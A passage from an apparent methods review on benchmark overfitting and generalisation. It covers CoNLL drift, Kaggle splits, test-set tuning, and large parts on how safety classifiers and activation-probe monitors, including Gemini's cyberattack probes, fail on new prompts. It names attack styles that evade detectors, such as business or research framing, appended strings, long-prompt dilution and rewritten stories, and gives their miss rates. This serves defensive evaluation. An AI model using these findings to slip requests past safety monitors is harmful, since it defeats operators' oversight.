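A benchmark can also become outdated. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, examined a test in which models mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, nearly all of them from 5 to 7 December 1996. They collected and labelled articles from the same news agency for the same three days in 2020. To keep their labelling consistent with the original, they mixed in some of the old articles, and their labels for these agreed closely with the published ones (F1 of 95.5).

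They trained more than 20 models on the original training articles and compared F1 on the two test sets. The relative change from the old test to the new one ranged from −20% to +1%. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 2.7 points on the new one, so on average, progress on the old benchmark carried over to the new test.

Some models did not follow that average. Systems built on Flair and ELMo, two methods of representing words by their context, had done exceptionally well on the old test but lost 5% to 6% on the new one, and several dropped seven or eight places in the ranking. A large drop among former leaders looks like adaptive overfitting, so Liu and Ritter tested for it. They pooled the original articles, divided them again into training, development and test sets of the same sizes, and retrained the models. If years of development had fitted these designs to the old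 test articles, they should do worse on a different selection from the same period.

| Model | Change in F1 on 2020 articles | Change in F1 on the new split of old articles |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | −20.3% | +2.5% |
| ELMo-based | −5.7% | +1.6% |
| Flair | −5.6% | +0.8% |
| BERT-large | −2.0% | +0.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | +0.6% | +0.4% |

All but two of the 17 models Liu and Ritter retrained did better on the new split, so overfitting can't explain losses of 5% or 20%. But they made only one new split and acknowledge that it may be easier than average, which could hide an overfitting effect of a percent or two.

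They then looked for a cause in the older text used to pretrain the models. ELMo's pretraining text came mostly from news of 2007 to 2011. When they rebuilt ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019, its F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, and its drop from the old test to the new one shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. Flair's drop shrank from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of that improvement came from a lower score on the old test. Changing only the suspected cause, as in the ELMo experiment, gives much stronger evidence than the pattern of drops alone.

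### Competitions with a public and a private half

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, lets researchers look for adaptive overfitting without any distribution shift. It randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the ranking. Since a random split gives both parts the same distribution, the amount by which public scores are systematically higher than private ones measures the adaptivity gap.

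*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly between −2 and +2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Even the largest of these, with 35,247 submissions, showed no substantial difference.

Five competitions had larger differences, and each had a flaw that could explain the difference. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or the private part had only 90 to 209 examples.

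The best submissions are worth examining separately because their entrants had probably responded most to the public scores. Among the top 10% in one of the four largest competitions, the public score was about a point too high, while in another it was too low. Differences that would rarely arise by chance were more common among the top submissions than expected, but with about 200,000 test examples even a tiny difference is improbable. The researchers conclude that mild overfitting occurred in some competitions and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for measuring accuracy. That would be too few for measuring a TPR at a 0.1% FPR.

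Changes in rank would have been a misleading measure of overfitting here. If hundreds of entrants have almost the same true accuracy, chance will reorder them on the private part of the test set even if nobody has overfitted.

Kaggle's entrants knew that the private part of the test data would decide the result, so they had a strong reason not to trust small gains on the public part. Researchers who publish scores on an old benchmark don't face a later test on hidden data. The competitions therefore show that heavy reuse of test data need not cause much overfitting, but researchers with other incentives could overfit more.

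### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by breaking the rule against tuning on test data. They used two image tasks and three text tasks, with eight models for each. One of the text tasks, MRPC, asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each model they repeated these steps 30 times:

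1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the highest validation accuracy, and separately the one with the highest test accuracy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the first from that of the second.

Across 36,000 trained models, choosing a model on the test set produced a real but small gain. It averaged 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, depending on the model, and 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect in all 40 combinations of model and task. The design almost guarantees significance, because the model with the highest test accuracy can never score below the others in its set of 30, so only the size of the gain is informative.

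Tuning on the test set raised all the models' scores by similar amounts and barely changed their ranking. On MRPC, only one pair of adjacently ranked models swapped places. Models can therefore keep their ranking in a replication even if tuning inflated all their original scores by about a point. The drop on the matched SQuAD set was also about that size, but such a small inflation can't account for drops of 14 or 17 points.

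Fregonara and colleagues argue from this result that researchers should be allowed to tune on test data if they report it. This works only if everyone tunes on test data. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both were chosen on validation data. If only RoBERTa's developer had chosen on test data, RoBERTa would have scored 87.1% and appeared to win by almost a point. The argument also depends on measuring accuracy, because lucky choices could raise the true positive rate at a strict false positive rate by more than they raise accuracy.

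The experiment covers one search with independent random settings. A researcher who uses each result to plan the next trial, or a field that does so for years, could overfit more. Searches that use only the validation data have a similar problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how continued tuning can pick settings that do worse on new data than settings found earlier. It reports no overtuning in about 60% of searches and lists neural networks among the more susceptible methods.

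Fregonara and colleagues suggest that one reason the gains are small is that the same settings often perform best on both validation and test data. Another possible explanation is that a finished model contains little information about the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses a proposal to measure overfitting by the length of a model's description. The description is meant for a reader who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. Only a few models can have short descriptions, so, as with the Ladder, there is little chance that one will fit the test set by luck.

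### Safety classifiers on newly written prompts

Safety classifiers, which check prompts for harmful requests before a chatbot answers them, have shown much larger drops. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best classifier overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the classifiers may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the public prompts, but adds that the experiment can't prove contamination.

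Apart from novelty, the two sets differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that flagged everything would be right on 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones. One that seldom flagged anything would do far worse on the new set than on the public one, even if its behaviour had not changed.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Young reports each classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts for both sets combined. Since the new set has only ten harmless prompts, the number of harmful prompts each classifier caught in that set can vary by at most ten, so the true positive rate on each set must fall within a narrow range.

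| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied TPR, public | Implied TPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy while its TPR barely changed, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for the best generalisation, but its small drop is no reason to prefer it. Its TPR also barely changed, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

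The correction changes little for the three strongest classifiers. Qwen3Guard-8B's TPR fell by more than 50 points, and WildGuard and the larger Granite model each lost between 31 and 48. Sampling error on 135 new harmful prompts can't explain falls this large.

Harder prompts could explain the higher error rate on the new test set. The public benchmark JailbreakBench mostly contains plainly worded harmful requests, whereas many of the new prompts present a request as research or ordinary business. Taken together, the ten classifiers were wrong on 97% of the business prompts and 77% of the research prompts, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench. Young wrote the new prompts for this study and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt given as an example of a new attack asks which security mechanisms protect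 against social engineering, and a classifier may well be right to let it through.

The classifiers' errors on other public prompts are evidence against simple memorisation. They misclassified 57% of one public collection of jailbreaks and 55% of another, even though their developers had access to both. If contamination explained the high scores on public prompts, it would have to be limited to some classifiers or some datasets.

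Harder prompts therefore probably explain much of the drop shared by the three strongest classifiers. Qwen3Guard-8B's further drop fits contamination better, but it could also mean that the classifier relies more on explicit harmful wording. A replication could separate these explanations by using new prompts written with JailbreakBench's own method to isolate the effect of novelty, and old requests rewritten in a business style to isolate the effect of style.

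Evidence from other safety benchmarks doesn't settle whether classifiers have overfitted. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 safety classifiers across eight domains and finds that those which do well in one part of a domain, such as social media messages, usually do well in its other parts. It interprets this as a sign that they haven't merely overfitted to narrow categories, but classifiers that rely on a shortcut common to a whole domain could produce the same result. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests classifiers on new threats from a working chatbot service, which none of them had seen, and tracks their scores on six public benchmarks. Using unseen threats guards against contamination, but a gap between these scores and the benchmark scores could still come from harder prompts or the change of source rather than overfitting.

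### Equal test scores and unequal generalisation

Two models can score the same on a matched test and behave very differently on a shifted one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

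McCoy and colleagues tested 100 models, which all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. Pairs of models gave the same label to 93% of these sentences on average. The models were then tested on a set designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The ordinary test scores varied too little to predict these differences.

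D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models by chance, because neither the training data nor the ordinary test determines which one.

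*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that compared the weights of the same 100 models. The analysis found that the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate low-error regions, so the good and bad runs seem to differ in kind. A developer can't expect a little more training to move a model from one region to the other.

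Some of the variation in test scores between training runs is noise from the choice of test texts. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences in quality by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was only 0.21 points. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation set beat the average run by just 0.09 points on the test set, so the best published score from many such runs would reflect luck. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

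Whether one training run is enough evidence depends on the claim. A developer deploying one finished detector needs to test only that detector on shifted texts. A researcher who claims that a training method makes detectors more robust needs several runs, because a lucky run of a poor method can beat an unlucky run of a good one. Three of Mady and colleagues' runs spanned 10.7 points, which shows that this can happen with detectors of machine-written text.

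The formula for untested transformations also applies to independent training runs. If three runs all pass a shifted test, up to 63% of further runs could fail it, at 95% confidence. If ten runs all pass, this upper limit falls to 26%.

### Reading a pattern of results

The table combines scores on four kinds of text. "Matched" means a new test set built the same way as the original, and "shifted" means one that comes from another source or contains altered texts. The comparisons assume that each test has the same false positive rate, or at least the same mix of classes.

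| Training texts | Old test | New matched test | Shifted test | Possible explanations | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Low | Overfitting to the training texts; an old test set that already differs from them | Pool the texts, split them at random and train again |
| High | High | Much lower for the most heavily tuned models | Lower | Adaptive overfitting; old test texts in the training data; a trait those models share, such as outdated pre-training text | Retrain on a random new split; search the training data for near-copies; change the shared trait alone |
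| High | High | Slightly lower for all models | Lower | Harder texts or less consistent labels; similar overfitting by all models | Have people answer old and new items mixed together; score a model that nobody tuned on the old test |
| High | High | High | Low for all models | A misplaced threshold; poorer ranking, perhaps from a shortcut; harder texts | Re-tune the threshold on new benign texts and measure the TPR; compare with human performance |
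| High | High | High | High for some runs, low for others | Underspecification; too few shifted texts for a reliable score | Train at least ten runs and score each on more shifted texts |
| High | High | Not available | Low | Adaptive overfitting, contamination, a shift or harder texts | Build a matched test set |
| High | High | High | High | Generalisation to this shift; a shifted test that is too similar to the training texts | Search for near-copies; test on a source that differs more |

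## Detectors measured on real users' text

Researchers collected, altered or commissioned most of the test texts described so far. Real traffic, such as the prompts that users send to a chatbot, contains topics and writing habits that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. It is the best source for measuring the realised FPR at the threshold an operator uses, but a poor one for measuring the TPR because most of it has no labels.

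### What unlabelled traffic can measure

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, and its operator uses the idealised detector with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 750 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, or 1.07% of all traffic. The operator can tell without any labels that the FPR is at most about 1.1%, because attacks are rare and the flagged harmless prompts can't outnumber all flagged prompts. Labelling a few hundred flagged prompts would refine the estimate by showing that about 93% of them are harmless.

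If attackers change their style and the TPR falls to 20%, the number of flags drops only from 10,740 to 10,190, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. The 800 missed attacks are among nearly 990,000 unflagged prompts. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged prompts would contain about eight of them, compared with two or three before the change, so even labelling that many would give only a rough estimate of the TPR.

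Researchers usually combine harmless text from real users with attacks from published collections. They can then measure the false positive rate in real use, but the true positive rate only on attacks that somebody has already found.

### Thresholds from curated prompts on real chats

Tehabsim and colleagues used this design to test whether thresholds set on curated prompts hold on real chats. They compared four detectors that examine a language model's internal computation:

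- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless reference prompts from its malicious ones.

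They added a baseline that flags prompts with unusually high perplexity, and ran all five on four openly available chat models.

They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. They then applied it unchanged to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real chats, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had an FPR above 5%, though one was only just above, at 5.2%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts but caught fewer than 4% of the attacks.

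A calibration set of 200 prompts leaves the true FPR uncertain, so some of these rates could exceed 5% by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would seldom produce a measured FPR above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat.

Calibration-set size could also have distorted their comparison of thresholds from Dolly and from real chats, because the ToxicChat calibration set, at about 1,000 prompts, was larger than the Dolly set. They therefore repeated the ToxicChat calibration for MTK with subsets the size of the Dolly set. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the difference came from the source of the prompts, not their number.

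MTK and the linear probe have this problem partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which puts the threshold too low. A developer who calibrates on leftover training data risks the same error. This resemblance can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the perplexity baseline has no reference prompts and still wrongly flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat.

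Thresholds set on one collection of real chats worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did, although the match wasn't exact.

### The cost of re-tuning on real prompts

Re-tuning on ToxicChat brought most false-positive rates close to 5%, but many attacks then scored below the threshold. The table gives results for Llama-2, with TPR averaged over twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, re-tuned to 5% FPR | TPR, re-tuned to 1% FPR |
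|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity baseline | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Re-tuning lowered the linear probe's TPR from 95.4% to 70.5%, but it didn't make the probe worse, because the probe had reached 95.4% only by flagging a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. Both columns use the same attacks, so the drop comes entirely from the harmless prompts. Real users write more harmless prompts that score like attacks than Dolly contains, so the drop is a ranking loss.

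At the 1% FPR target, none of the four internal detectors had a mean TPR above 41.6% on any language model, even though their mean AUROCs reached 0.962. Detection also failed almost completely on individual attack families. In one family, every prompt ends in an added string of characters. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks on Llama-3, but caught only one of 500 at the threshold re-tuned for 5% FPR. The actual FPR at that threshold was 3.2%. An idealised detector with the same AUROC would catch about 55% of the attacks at that FPR.

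On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks in this family at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Their scores are so tightly bunched that a threshold flagging eleven more of the 500 harmless test prompts is enough to catch every attack. The bunching might have arisen because the published attacks in this family all contain the same request. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues made versions with 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3.

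The perplexity baseline was weak on average, but it caught all of the original 500 attacks on three of the four language models, even at the 1% target. An operator could use it to cover this gap, but the gaps differ between detectors. In 11 of the 16 combinations without the baseline, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% target.

### Helping one family at the expense of others

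A developer who discovers such a gap might give the detector examples from the family of attacks it missed. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like the missed attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They re-tuned the threshold to a 5% false positive rate each time and averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts.

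| Language model | TPR on the missed family, control | With examples of it | Mean TPR on the other eleven, control | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples closed the gap, but detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, they didn't improve detection of the missed family, and detection of the others fell by 32 points.

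One change can affect every family because of how MTK scores prompts. At each layer, it finds the harmless reference prompts nearest to the incoming prompt and counts how many malicious reference prompts are nearer. It flags prompts whose sequence of counts across the layers is unusual for harmless text. New malicious references change the counts for all prompts, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold. The experiment kept the total number of references fixed, so some of the loss may also come from having fewer ordinary malicious examples.

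When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts at random on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, the TPR on the same family ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the complete published configuration with 50 random seeds, and the developers' published seed ranked first by average AUROC on three language models and second on the fourth. Nobody outside the project knows how the developers chose those seeds, but a user who draws a new reference set will probably get somewhat lower scores.

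### What failed in probes built for Gemini

Developers can test on traffic that outside researchers never see. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

The training, calibration and test data differed by design. For ordinary traffic, the training prompts came from one Google product and the calibration and test prompts from another. The calibration prompts also weren't about programming, while the test prompts were. Attacks that develop over several turns of conversation appeared in training but not in calibration. Neither the training nor the calibration data included very long prompts, known jailbreaks, or attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

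Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a harmless security question. The table shows how five probes performed at these thresholds.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
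|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights for each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. At that length, a 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of the tokens being averaged, so it barely changes the first probe's score. Taking the maximum instead causes false alarms, because a long text has many more chances to contain one high-scoring token. If each harmless token independently had a one in 100,000 chance of a high score, about 1% of 1,000-token prompts would contain a high-scoring token, compared with almost all 900,000-token prompts. Averaging over short windows and taking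 the highest average avoids most errors of both kinds.

Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues selected the window-based probe, which needed only short training prompts. They chose it partly on its results on the long test prompts, so its figures may be slightly too favourable. This bias is much too small to explain the contrast with 99% and 88%.

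Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks, although its training had included multi-turn examples. Whole language models used as classifiers also missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the attacks in long prompts.

The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary programming prompts, which came from real users of a single product. The long prompts are partly artificial, because Kramár and colleagues made them by adding public code to shorter prompts. Security experts or language models wrote most of the attacks, so even a company with access to its own traffic relied on constructed attacks to measure the true positive rate.

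### False positives on non-native writing

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report the best-known finding about how detectors of machine-written text perform on real writers in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of these essays as machine-written, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 exam essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

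The two groups differ in age and task as well as first language, so the comparison alone can't identify the cause. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, and the average FPR dropped to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the FPR rose to 56.7%. This supports their explanation that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, which makes human text look machine-written. The edited essays are no longer purely human, so "false positive" applies only loosely to them. Liang and colleagues describe their samples as small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

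*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than those of native-speaking schoolchildren, because grammatical errors raised perplexity more than a limited vocabulary lowered it. None of the three kinds of detector tested showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest, a word-frequency classifier, flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An unfamiliar genre did far more harm to this classifier, which flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared with 1.0% of human texts from its training sources.

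In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram on English essays from real applications to an American master's programme. They used essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT as known human writing. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, so if errors were independent, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay would be at most about 0.16%. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

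These rates are far below the 61% reported in 2023, but a moderate difference between groups could have gone unnoticed. About 1,580 applicants across all six cycles submitted English-test scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, an FPR of 0.8% corresponds to about six people. Isley and colleagues also chose strict settings for both detectors to keep the FPR below 1% on the same pre-ChatGPT applications, so it may be slightly higher on new ones.

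Isley and colleagues removed leftover formatting, page headers and printed essay questions before scoring the essays. This changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which would otherwise have been labelled "AI". An office that submits raw files could therefore get more false positives from the same detector.

*Style as a Confound* reports very high false positive rates for some detectors, but it has no comparison group of native writers, so these rates don't show a bias against non-native writers. One of the paper's three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

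The 2023 result is therefore good evidence about the detectors of that time but weak evidence about current ones. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully developed detectors needn't be biased against non-native writers. An institution still has to test its detector, at the threshold it uses, on texts from the people it assesses.

### Old logs, automatic labels and changing users

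Real text is often old by the time researchers test on it. The papers that introduced ToxicChat and WildChat appeared in 2023 and 2024, and people may now use chatbots for different tasks or write longer prompts. Like Shen and colleagues' peer reviews, the admissions essays known to be human-written are also old, so the low FPR on those essays may not hold for essays written today.

Writing seems to have changed since ChatGPT was released. In *Style as a Confound*, professional editing lowered the average score from MAGE's detector by 0.130 before the release but by only 0.031 afterwards. The paper suggests that recent writing increasingly resembles the text that detectors were trained on. Another possible reason is that many authors now polish their drafts with a language model before editors see them, which leaves less to change.

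Labels are another source of error. WildChat's harmless prompts were labelled automatically, so some prompts counted as false positives may be real attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, and the results hardly changed. A few wrong labels couldn't explain a realised FPR of 20%, but they could distort a strict threshold. For example, an operator might re-tune to 1% FPR on 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts when five of the ten above the threshold are really attacks. The true FPR would then be about 0.5%, and the idealised detector's TPR would fall from 75% to about 66%.

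Even a careful reader may not be able to label an essay correctly. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge which of 100 essays were machine-written. The officers' AUROC was 0.70 against GPTZero's labels. No independent record showed who had used AI, so Isley and colleagues couldn't estimate how many machine-written essays the detectors missed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) adds that language learners may use AI legitimately to polish their own ideas. Whether flagging such an essay is a false positive depends on the institution's rules.

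People also change their behaviour in response to detectors. Liang and colleagues warned that non-native writers might turn to AI tools to avoid false accusations, which would make their essays partly machine-written. The master's programme changed its admissions process after seeing Isley and colleagues' results, so future applicants will write under different conditions from those in the study. Attackers have even more reason to adapt, but Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published attacks by people who weren't trying to evade these detectors. An operator can measure the FPR before launch by running a detector silently on live traffic, but that rate comes from users who don't yet know that their text might be flagged.
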